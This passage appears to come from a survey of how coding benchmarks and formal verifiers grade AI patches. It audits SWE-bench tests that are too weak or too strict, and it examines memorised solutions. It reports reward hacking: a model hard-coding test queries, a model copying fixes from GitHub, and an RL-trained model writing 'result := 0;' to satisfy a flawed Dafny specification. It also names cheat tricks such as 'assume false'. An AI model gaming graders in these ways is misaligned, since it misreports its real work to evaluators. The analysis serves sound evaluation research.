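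It is not always clear which fault a test has. Yu and colleagues count the patches that mishandle numeric passwords as wrong, and their new test rejects them. But their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so someone who thinks a password setting should always be a string could argue that the new test requires an unstated detail.

### Tests that state a general rule

In a property-based test, the tester writes a rule that every result must satisfy, and a tool generates the inputs. Suppose the task is to find a divisor of a whole number n other than 1 and n. An ordinary test that expects 3 for n = 15 would wrongly reject a program that returns 5. A property-based test can instead check that the result is strictly between 1 and n and divides n, so it accepts both answers.

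The generator must produce only valid inputs. Here, n must not be 1 or a prime, because such numbers have no divisor of the required kind and a correct program could fail on them. Liu and colleagues had the same problem and wrote preconditions for 83 of the 164 HumanEval tasks to filter out invalid generated inputs.

A general rule covers every valid input, but the test still tries only some of them. Consider this attempt at the divisor task:

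```
def divisor(n):
    d = 2
    while d * d < n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return d
        d += 1
    return n
```

The comparison should be `<=`. The mistake matters only when n is the square of a prime, such as 25, where the loop stops just before it reaches 5 and the function returns 25. Of the 921,501 valid inputs up to one million, 168 are squares of primes, so the probability p that a random valid input exposes the mistake is about 0.00018. If the generator draws valid inputs independently and with equal probability, the faulty function passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.83. A tester who chose n = 25 would catch the mistake. A program verifier could not prove that the code satisfies the rule for every valid n, because the code breaks it at n = 4.

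## SWE-bench tests that accept wrong patches

A wrong program can pass a finite set of tests, and several groups have tried to measure how often AI systems submit such programs on SWE-bench Verified. Their figures range from about 1% to 77%, mainly because they count different things.

### The tests that the benchmark leaves out

Wang and colleagues studied all 877 accepted patches from three coding systems. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, CodeStory had accepted patches for 311, LearnByInteract for 301 and OpenHands for 265.

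7.8% of these patches failed when the researchers also ran the test files that SWE-bench leaves out because the original pull request did not change them. They counted a failure only if the gold patch passed the same test, and they reran each test 20 times on the gold patch to exclude flaky tests, whose results vary from run to run. They ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing whitespace. This left 68 wrong patches. Removing them lowered the three systems' scores by 5.2, 4.6 and 3.8 percentage points.

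In one of these tasks, the patch had to make Django encode session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the tests in the changed files but failed a test elsewhere that checks the function for decoding the older format, apparently because that function could not read the patch's output.

Wang and colleagues call the missing tests a flaw in SWE-bench's validation process. The flaw is in the specification rather than the code. A test-running grader should pass a submission exactly when every test on the task's list T has passed. SWE-bench put only the changed files on that list, and the grading code followed it. An engineer could have proven that code correct, and all 68 wrong patches would still have passed. By contrast, the log-reading bugs repaired by UTBoost, an earlier audit, were coding faults that a proof could have exposed.

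If the specification had required every test in the project to pass, the same code could not have been proved correct, because it skips most test files. But that specification would reject a working patch over a stray space at the end of a line or a flaky test that happened to fail. Wang and colleagues recommend running all the developers' tests by default and excluding those that do not test functionality. Someone still has to decide which tests those are, even if the grading code is formally verified.

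### Searching for a difference from the gold patch

A patch can pass all of a project's own tests and still be wrong. To find such patches, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. If a patch is wrong and the gold patch is right, the two must behave differently in some situation, so PatchDiff looks for a test that one passes and the other fails:

1. It skips any patch that is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
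2. It runs the project's tests and records the chain of function calls that leads from each test to the code that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself a test becomes a target, since developers usually have specific expectations about functions they test directly. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets per patch, preferring those with the shortest chains.
3. For each target, it gives the language model GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model gets two rounds to repair tests that fail with both.
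4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' own tests had caught only 45 of these 260.

One of them is CodeStory's SymPy patch from the previous section, which skips the check for imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off. The check uses `im(a)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate `a`. For a real number this is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. With evaluation off, however, `im(a)` returns something that Python treats as true whatever the coordinate is, so SymPy rejects every point with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The gold patch replaces `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which explicitly tests whether the imaginary part is nonzero.

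Both patches create the point (1, 2), as the issue requires. PatchDiff's test calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. SymPy raises the error with the gold patch but creates the point with CodeStory's patch. Although the issue does not require imaginary points to remain forbidden, CodeStory's patch is hard to defend because it breaks the rule stated in the error message.

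### From different behaviour to wrong behaviour

Most of the differences are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Another 6 fixed it for only some inputs. Three made unnecessary changes that did harm, such as a repeated line that put duplicate items in a list, and 2 contained plain coding errors.

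To estimate the total, the researchers assumed that the same share of all 260 patches was wrong, which gives about 74. They added 23 patches that had failed the projects' own tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged:

$$\frac{\tfrac{22}{77}\times 260+23}{877}\approx 0.11.$$

By this estimate, about 11% of accepted patches were wrong. The three systems made 1,500 attempts in total, so accepting about 97 wrong patches would raise their average score by 6.5 percentage points. The paper gives 6.4 points in its text and 6.2 in its abstract, and its counts fit 6.4 better.

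The researchers put the sampling error at 9.4 percentage points either way for the sample of 77, which would put the overall estimate between 8% and 14%. The 51 undecided patches could change the estimate more, because it counts none of them as wrong and would rise from 11% to 31% if all of them were. The estimate also leaves out any wrong patch that passed the projects' tests and for which PatchDiff found no distinguishing test.

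### New tests from plausible wrong patches

Yu and colleagues took a different approach with SWE-ABS. They strengthened the tests for each task and then graded existing patches again.

In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. SWE-ABS then uses program slicing to find code that these tests should exercise. It starts from the lines that the gold patch changed and follows dependencies to the lines that affect them and the lines they affect. It stays within the same function or class to keep the analysis manageable. A coverage tool shows which of these lines no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests to reach them.

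A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it. In the Django password task from the previous section, 25 patches omit the conversion to a string, including one from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, the top-scoring agent at the time. The original test runs the line that stores the password, so a coverage tool would count it as tested. But the only password in the test is already a string, so the test cannot reveal the missing conversion.

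The second stage looks for such mistakes. GPT-5 alters the gold patch so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. A majority vote of three language-model judgments determines whether the alteration concerns the issue and really changes the behaviour. When a wrong version also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes another test that the gold patch passes and the wrong version fails. When an altered version the models consider equivalent to the gold patch fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

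Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%), with at least one rejection in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). TRAE's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth. The score of live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 77.40% to 65.40%, but it rose from second place to first.

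Most of the effect came from asking GPT-5 for more tests. These initial tests caught wrong patches in 190 tasks. Slicing and coverage raised the number to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have stricter tests. The best agent had solved only 45.89% of the full SWE-Bench Pro set, yet on 150 of its tasks the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers chose these 150 only from tasks that at least one agent had passed.

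### Whether the new tests reject correct patches

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. The results above already include the researchers' corrections to the 53 tasks whose new tests were too closely tied to the gold patch.

Yu and colleagues also report results without these 53 tasks, whose tests needed correction by hand. The tests then reject 1,683 patches (15.2%) across 206 tasks, instead of 2,184 across 251, and lower scores by an average of 11.22 points instead of 14.56. The 53 tasks therefore account for nearly a quarter of the rejections.

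Among tasks where the tests reject at least one patch, the repaired tests still reject about 11 patches per task, compared with about 8 for the other tasks. This might be because some repaired tests are still too strict, or because agents make more mistakes on those tasks.

Two of the researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the rest to type and boundary errors. Because every category is a kind of error, this classification cannot be used to estimate how many correct patches the tests reject. That would require people to judge a sample of rejected patches with "correct" as a possible verdict, as Wang and colleagues did.

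UTBoost shows how much the number of wrong patches found depends on the search method. It also used a language model to write new tests for SWE-bench, but it did not look for untested lines or generate wrong patches for the new tests to catch. According to Yu and colleagues, its tests reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%, and those patches come from 10 tasks. A low rate of detected errors can therefore mean that the original tests were good or that the new ones were weak.

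### How many tasks a wrong patch can pass

Li and colleagues asked whether the tests for a task would accept a wrong patch, even one that no agent had submitted. They altered the gold patches and found that in 77% of tasks, at least one altered version passed.

Thirty-two mechanical rules for altering the code, such as replacing a condition with `False` or swapping `and` with `or`, produced versions that passed the tests in 50 tasks, while a language model produced them in 380. The model could change several parts of the code together, and it was given the existing tests, so it could target behaviour they did not check. More than half of the passing versions from each method altered a condition, which suggests that tests often leave some branch of the new code unchecked.

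In one of their examples, an agent makes the same kind of mistake. A Django issue asks for a change to how the function `escape()` formats text. Another function, `urlize()`, has to reverse that formatting before it processes web addresses, so the gold patch changes both. TRAE's patch changes only `escape()`, but it passed because the developers' tests didn't check whether `urlize()` handles the new format. The researchers' new test runs the two functions together and rejects the patch.

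Li and colleagues produced 1,014 tests that met their conditions, covering 211 of the 385 tasks in which an altered patch passed. These tests lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The drop is much smaller than 77% might suggest, partly because the new tests cover only some of the affected tasks, and partly because agents may not make the mistakes that a model generates to get past the existing tests.

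A smaller audit, Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), also attacked the tests deliberately by having Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In later rounds, the model received feedback on why its earlier attempts had failed. The first version of the paper reported that the tests for 14 tasks (28.5%) accepted an incorrect patch.

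*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 28.5% as a finding about SWE-bench Verified tasks, without the sample size. Rajan has since corrected the figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks. In three of the original 14 tasks, the only patches that passed turned out to contain the gold fix, so the tests had correctly accepted them.

If the 49 tasks were a random sample, 11 out of 49 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 36%. But they all come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so they represent the benchmark less well than a random sample would.

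The rate also depends on the attacking model and whether it sees the gold patch. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, 30 lines of the gold patch, and in a single run it found wrong patches that passed in 28 of the 49 tasks (57.1%). Without the gold patch, the same model succeeded in 32.0% of tasks.

Tests in newer benchmarks also accept wrong patches. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and the tests accepted a wrong patch on 23 of them. One of these patches handled database queries by looking them up in a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The previous section described this kind of program, which stores the expected answers, as a theoretical possibility.

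### Why the percentages differ

| Study | What it counts | What counts as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, as reported by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 accepted patches | Fails a new UTBoost test | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 accepted patches | Fails one of the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | Estimate based on human judgment | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 accepted patches | Fails a new SWE-ABS test | 19.8% |
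| Rajan | 49 tasks | Tests accept a deliberately wrong patch from Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 accepted patches | Behaves differently from the gold patch (not necessarily wrong) | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 tasks | At least one agent's patch fails a new test | 50.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 500 tasks | Tests accept an altered gold patch | 77.0% |

A share of tasks and a share of patches answer different questions. One wrong patch is enough for a task to count, so the share of tasks can only grow as researchers examine more patches. Yu and colleagues had about 22 accepted patches per task. If each had independently had a 19.78% chance of rejection, a task with 22 patches would have contained at least one rejected patch with probability

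$$1-(1-0.1978)^{22}\approx 0.99.$$

Only half of the tasks had any rejected patches, and those tasks had nearly nine each on average. One would expect this concentration if many agents made the same mistake and the original tests missed it, but also if an overly strict new test rejected many correct patches at once. The concentration therefore does not show which patches are wrong.

The share of vulnerable tasks also does not measure how much weak tests raise agents' scores. Rajan tried to measure this in the first version, using 134 sets of results submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Models passed the 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, which seemed to show that weak tests inflated their scores. In the revised analysis, choosing which tasks to flag at random produced a gap that large 8% of the time. Without the three tasks flagged by mistake,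 the gap fell to 7.6 points.

The standard for calling a patch wrong can matter even more. Rajan's audit of DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, examined 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models and found that 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the task. Two language models screened these cases and agreed that 47 (3.5%) were wrong. A stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12 (0.9% of the 1,344), found 20 harmless and left 15 uncertain. No person checked these verdicts, so even the smallest figure depends on language models' judgment.

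### The gold patch as a stand-in for the task

All of these studies use the gold patch to represent the intended task. Wang and colleagues look for differences between a patch and the gold patch before they judge it. Yu and colleagues require the gold patch to pass every new test, as do Li and colleagues. Rajan checks whether a supposedly wrong patch behaves differently from the gold patch. The method is practical because every task comes with a gold patch that the project's maintainers accepted, while nobody has written down everything they wanted.

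If the gold patch contains a mistake, a system's patch with the same mistake will look correct. A correct patch may also differ from the gold patch because the issue left a choice open. Of the 4 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly correct, 2 differed only because the gold patch contained changes unrelated to resolving the issue.

A task from the plotting library Matplotlib shows why Wang and colleagues could not decide on so many others. The issue reports that saving a figure with Python's `pickle` module fails because the figure contains a canvas object that `pickle` cannot save. CodeStory's patch removes the canvas before saving and leaves it empty when the figure is loaded again, which Wang and colleagues describe as a common way to handle such problems. With the gold patch, the canvas remains accessible after loading, but the issue doesn't mention whether it should.

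A test that looks for the canvas after loading would accept the gold patch and reject CodeStory's. Whether that test catches a wrong patch or rejects a correct one depends on what the maintainers wanted. Running more tests against the gold patch cannot settle this, because the gold patch shows what one developer chose but not whether that choice was required.

Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of patches behaved differently from the gold patch. They did not claim that all of these were incorrect, and could confirm an error in only 22 of the 77 they inspected. Li and colleagues, who call the gold patch the "authoritative oracle", describe the whole 29.6% as incorrect.

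A stricter rule counts a patch as wrong only if it fails on an input mentioned in the issue. Rajan's corrected rate falls from 22.4% to 8.2% (4 of 49 tasks) under this rule. The rule avoids penalizing reasonable choices about behavior the issue didn't specify, but it would also accept CodeStory's SymPy patch, because the issue's only example is the point (1, 2).

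## SWE-bench tests that reject correct patches

Tests that are too strict are harder to identify than weak tests, which can be exposed by a single wrong patch that passes. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a failing patch may simply be wrong, so someone has to judge it against an issue written in ordinary English.

OpenAI tried to remove overly strict tests when it built SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI released the 500 that remained as a more reliable measure (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). In February 2026, it reported that many overly strict tests were still in the benchmark.

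### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked the faults they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the problems had material faults. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue does not specify. In 18.8%, they checked functionality that the issue does not ask for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

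These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 problems. The total of 82 is 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI chose and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the share for the whole benchmark. Faults are probably rarer among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being ones o3 struggled with, and faulty tests are one reason a model struggles. However, o3 could also have passed some unfair tests by happening to make the required choice.

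The engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had failed in at least one of 64 runs, so the audit could miss false accepts. If a problem's tests are so weak that a wrong patch passes, and o3 submits that patch in all 64 runs, the grader records 64 successes and the engineers never see the problem. The audit therefore can't show whether SWE-bench Verified understates or overstates models' abilities.

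### Correct patches that fail

The Pylint task mentioned earlier shows how a single name can decide the verdict. The issue gives a class whose constructor takes an argument `a: str = None` and asks for "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. The test file contains this import:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

A patch that puts the new logic into an existing function fails at this line. OpenAI concedes that some models might think of creating `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't require it.

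In the SymPy task, sympy-18199, the tests also cover two issues that the description omits. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. For `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, for instance, 0⁵ and 289 both leave remainder 0. A short check for this case resolves the issue.

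The original pull request also made the function work when p is not prime. For example, x² ≡ 4 (mod 15) has the solutions 2, 7, 8 and 13, and finding them takes considerably more than a check for zero.

Tests can also require a specific value that the issue leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django task in which a date widget crashes if a request contains a very large year. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash, but the test checks that the widget returns the exact string `0-0-0`. The widget already returns other invalid dates unchanged, and a patch that does the same for very large years stops the crash but fails the test.

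### When a pass is evidence of memory

A model that passes a test requiring a detail missing from the task description has guessed the detail, inferred it from the repository, or remembered it from training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. Django added this parameter in version 4.1, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had "maybe added" it "around 4.1 or 4.2".

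How much a pass reveals depends on how easily a model could guess the detail. Suppose a model remembers the original fix for 20% of tasks, and passes 90% of the time when it does. If it has only a 5% chance of guessing the detail otherwise, the probability that it remembered the fix, given that it passed, is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.05}\approx 0.82.$$

If the detail is an obvious name that the model would choose half the time, the probability falls to 0.31. These numbers are invented to illustrate why passing a test that requires an arbitrary string is more suspicious than passing one that requires `get_annotation`.

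OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the gold patch, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced material from some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the issue and the gold patch when given only a task's number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so its findings establish that the models had seen some solutions, but not how much this raised their scores.

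Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the broader claim that public data invalidate such benchmarks. Press (2026) argues that models do not memorise the answers, because scores start near zero. Low initial scores are good evidence about the first models tested, but weaker evidence about models trained later, after the solutions have been public for longer. They also do not explain how GPT-5.2 knew about `edit_only`.

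### Independent counts for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI conducted both the audit and the search for memorisation, and it competes on the benchmark it was criticising. The Decoder notes a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI had also created SWE-bench Verified, so it was reporting faults in its own screening.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, later found the same kinds of fault. They examined all 500 tasks by hand and found 68 (13.6%) in which the pull request does not match the issue. In 12 of these, the pull request resolves several issues but the description covers only one, as in the SymPy task. The 68 also include tasks whose pull requests were themselves defective, so the figure is not a count of tests that reject correct patches.

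They also checked the results of 131 agents and found only 34 tasks that none had solved. Agents must therefore have passed at least 48 of the 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty. OpenAI said the faults made problems "extremely difficult or impossible", but most of the 82 were evidently not impossible.

Aggarwal and Hu looked specifically for overly strict tests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the tests, but not the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as faulty only if both models answered no, which happened for 117 tasks, or 23.4%. On tasks that human reviewers had already classified, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If the same error rates hold for the whole benchmark, the true share of faulty tasks, q, satisfies

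$$0.234 \approx 0.89\,q+0.04\,(1-q),$$

which gives about 23% again. The assumption is generous, because the classified tasks were clear cases and borderline ones are harder to judge.

The researchers then tested the flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions that had failed only the tests for the issue. Of these, 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the originals were fair, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the failed patches for those tasks, 29% then passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches the researchers inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

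The difference between 61% and 29% is strong evidence that the flagged tests are stricter on average. But 61% is not the share of correct patches, since some wrong ones must have passed too. If every patch that passed were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound. The check is also not fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests was one of the two judges.

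Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is now labelled "Flawed", although Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. Epoch AI also excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs network access. A correct patch can fail on such tasks even if the tests require no unusual behaviour.

The research organisation METR took a more favourable view of the tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had project maintainers review patches that the grader had accepted, and assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch the grader had rejected. METR calls this assumption fairly reasonable. If a substantial share of the patches rejected by the grader are good, the method underestimates how often maintainers would accept a model's work. But a maintainer might still refuse some patches that resolve the issue,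 for instance because they want all three SymPy issues fixed together.

The same fault occurs in training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,001 tasks from the training collection SWE-Gym and found that 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable alternative fix. They confirmed each rejection by running the fix, but language models judged whether the fix was reasonable.

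### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has more detailed task descriptions. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* disputed this the next day. It reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, in which the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required functionality. One test, from the project flipt, required wrong behaviour. It covered an operator called "is not one of", which should return true for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. The test passed only if the operator returned false, because the developers had originally implemented it incorrectly and written the test to match.

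OpenAI's own audit followed in July. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task in its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%).
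- Five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%).

OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so both counts exclude any faults the filter missed.

The faults fell into four categories, three of which can make a correct patch fail. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt does not specify, underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce, and misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt that specifies one space when the hidden test requires two. The fourth category, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete patches pass.

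The reviewers disagreed most about low coverage. The agent-assisted review identified it as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), while the engineers identified it as the main fault in 9.4% (about 69). Unlike the February audit, this audit could find false accepts, because OpenAI had not limited it to problems that a model failed.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI named no replacement.

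Independent estimates are of similar size, but each has a weakness. Aggarwal and Hu found that their two judges flagged 35% of the public tasks, but they could not measure the false-alarm rate on Pro because they had no Pro tasks known to be sound. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, used a language model to judge patches for 30 randomly chosen tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found that the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones.

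### Broken tasks that models pass

When OpenAI published its audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, some of them must have been passed. Let B be the set of broken tasks, P the set that the best model passed, and N the number of tasks. Then

$$|B\cap P|\;\geq\;|B|+|P|-N.$$

In percentages, this gives 30 + 80.3 − 100 = 10.3, so at least about 10% of tasks were both broken and passed. This minimum holds only if every task the model failed was broken. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes and 144 failures, so the minimum is 200 − 144 = 56 tasks by the agent-assisted count and 249 − 144 = 105 by the engineers' count.

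Low-coverage tests explain part of this, because they let incomplete patches pass. But even if the model passed every task with low coverage as its main fault, it must also have passed at least 26 broken tasks with a different main fault by the first count, and at least 36 by the second.

A model that passes a test with an unstated requirement may have made the same choice as the original developer. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in SWE-bench Verified that nearly every top submission passes, although the tests demand a specific choice that the issue leaves open. A model may also have remembered the fix or looked it up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Copying satisfies any unstated requirement, because the copied patch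 contains the name or string that the tests expect.

### The makers' repairs

Scale AI, which developed SWE-bench Pro, responded in October 2026 with the revised version that Dan and colleagues describe. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark and about twice the share OpenAI had called broken. The two figures measure different things, since in 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests.

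Some of these repairs fixed ordinary bugs in the grader. One program that read test logs assigned results to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. Verifying the program against a suitable specification could have exposed that bug, but it could not have helped with the 141 tasks whose main fault was that the tests required something the instruction didn't mention.

One of those 141 asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, the test requires it to return `Sample` for the folder `Sample.app`. The original instruction did not mention removing `.app`, and every system tested on it failed. After the engineers added this requirement, all five systems they tried solved the task, which shows that the earlier failures came from the missing requirement and not from the difficulty of the programming.

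Dan and colleagues changed the instructions and left the hidden tests almost untouched. In the earlier notation, they moved the intended task I towards the specification S. To check that a changed instruction was sufficient, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, and kept it only if that engineer's solution passed. Changing the instructions cannot fix a test that requires wrong behaviour, so they discarded tasks whose tests were at fault.

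*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, instead includes repairs to the tests. In one task, three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 made a function accept a new text format, as requested. They failed because the test also required the function to convert an older format, but passed after the repair. Loosening a test can also make it accept wrong results, however. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, one loosened test accepted any absolute path that named Pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

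On the revised SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Some of those passes may be incorrect, because Rajan's audit showed that the revised tests still accept some wrong patches. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet does not remove fixes that a model memorised in training. But stating the requirements makes memory less of an advantage, because a model no longer has to recall an arbitrary name or string to pass.

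## Program verifiers and proof checkers as graders

A program verifier can grade code without running any tests. The task's author writes a precondition and a postcondition, and the grader passes a program only if the verifier proves that the postcondition holds for every valid input. Leaving aside correct programs that the verifier fails to prove, the specification accepts the set

$$S=\{P : \text{for every input } x,\ \text{pre}(x)\Rightarrow \text{post}(x,P(x))\}.$$

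Tests only sample the inputs. A verifier covers them all, so a program that errs on even one valid input cannot pass.

The formula itself can still be wrong. Take the task from the section on unit tests that asks for a divisor of n other than 1 and n. A correct Dafny specification for it looks like this:

```
method Divisor(n: nat) returns (d: nat)
  requires exists k :: 1 < k < n && n % k == 0
  ensures 1 < d < n && n % d == 0
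```

Suppose the author types `1 < d <= n` in the last line by mistake. A program that returns n then passes verification, because every positive number divides itself, but it is wrong on every valid input. A single test on n = 15 that accepted only 3 or 5 would have caught it. A mistake in a postcondition can affect every input, unlike a mistake in a test, which usually affects only one.

A correct program can also be rejected because its proof takes too long to check. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a program fails if Dafny needs more than 30 seconds to verify it.

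### Training a model with Dafny as the grader

Tan's MIT thesis, from May 2026, shows what can happen when a language model is rewarded for satisfying such formulas. The tasks came from the Vericoding benchmark's Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification and a method with an empty body. Tan used 618 prompts for training and 265 for validation.

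The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote eight programs for each training prompt, and the training algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The grader first tried to build each program and then to verify it, and it returned a staged reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}1.0 & \text{if the program builds and verifies,}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it builds but does not verify,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

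A program also scored 0 if it failed a check for cheating. The check compared its `requires` and `ensures` lines with the originals, ignoring whitespace. It also looked for the attribute `{:verify false}`, which makes Dafny skip a proof, and the statement `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept a contradiction, from which it can prove anything.

The mean reward on the validation prompts rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training prompts had reached 0.752. Tan interprets this as a sign of overfitting.

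These figures are mean rewards with partial credit, not pass rates. If a share v of programs verifies and a further share b builds but does not verify, the mean reward is v + 0.1b. Since v + b cannot exceed 1, a mean of 0.581 means that between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified. This uncertainty matters more when rewards are low. The starting value of 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of the programs verified, or that 22% built and none verified. One summary in the thesis lists the final 0.539 as "53.9%" next to other models' pass rates on APPS tasks, such as 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had five attempts per task. Tan offers those rates only as context.

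### Specification hacking and specification leakage

Tan read the programs logged for five of the validation prompts to find out how the model had earned its reward. The programs that verified were often very short, and as training went on, the model came to write nearly the same few lines each time.

In one of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, the method takes two numbers and a list, and its only postcondition, `ensures result >= 0`, requires the result to be non-negative. The model's program ignored the input and had a single line, `result := 0;`.

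Dafny correctly verified the program, since 0 is not negative, and the program earned the full reward of 1.0. Tan calls this specification hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying a flawed formal specification without doing the intended task.

Another task asks how much of a farm's area remains after some land is taken out. Its specification defines a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, which computes the answer from the farm's dimensions a and b as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The main postcondition requires the result to equal the helper's value.

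The model wrote `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);` and again earned 1.0. Tan calls this specification leakage, because the specification gives away the solution.

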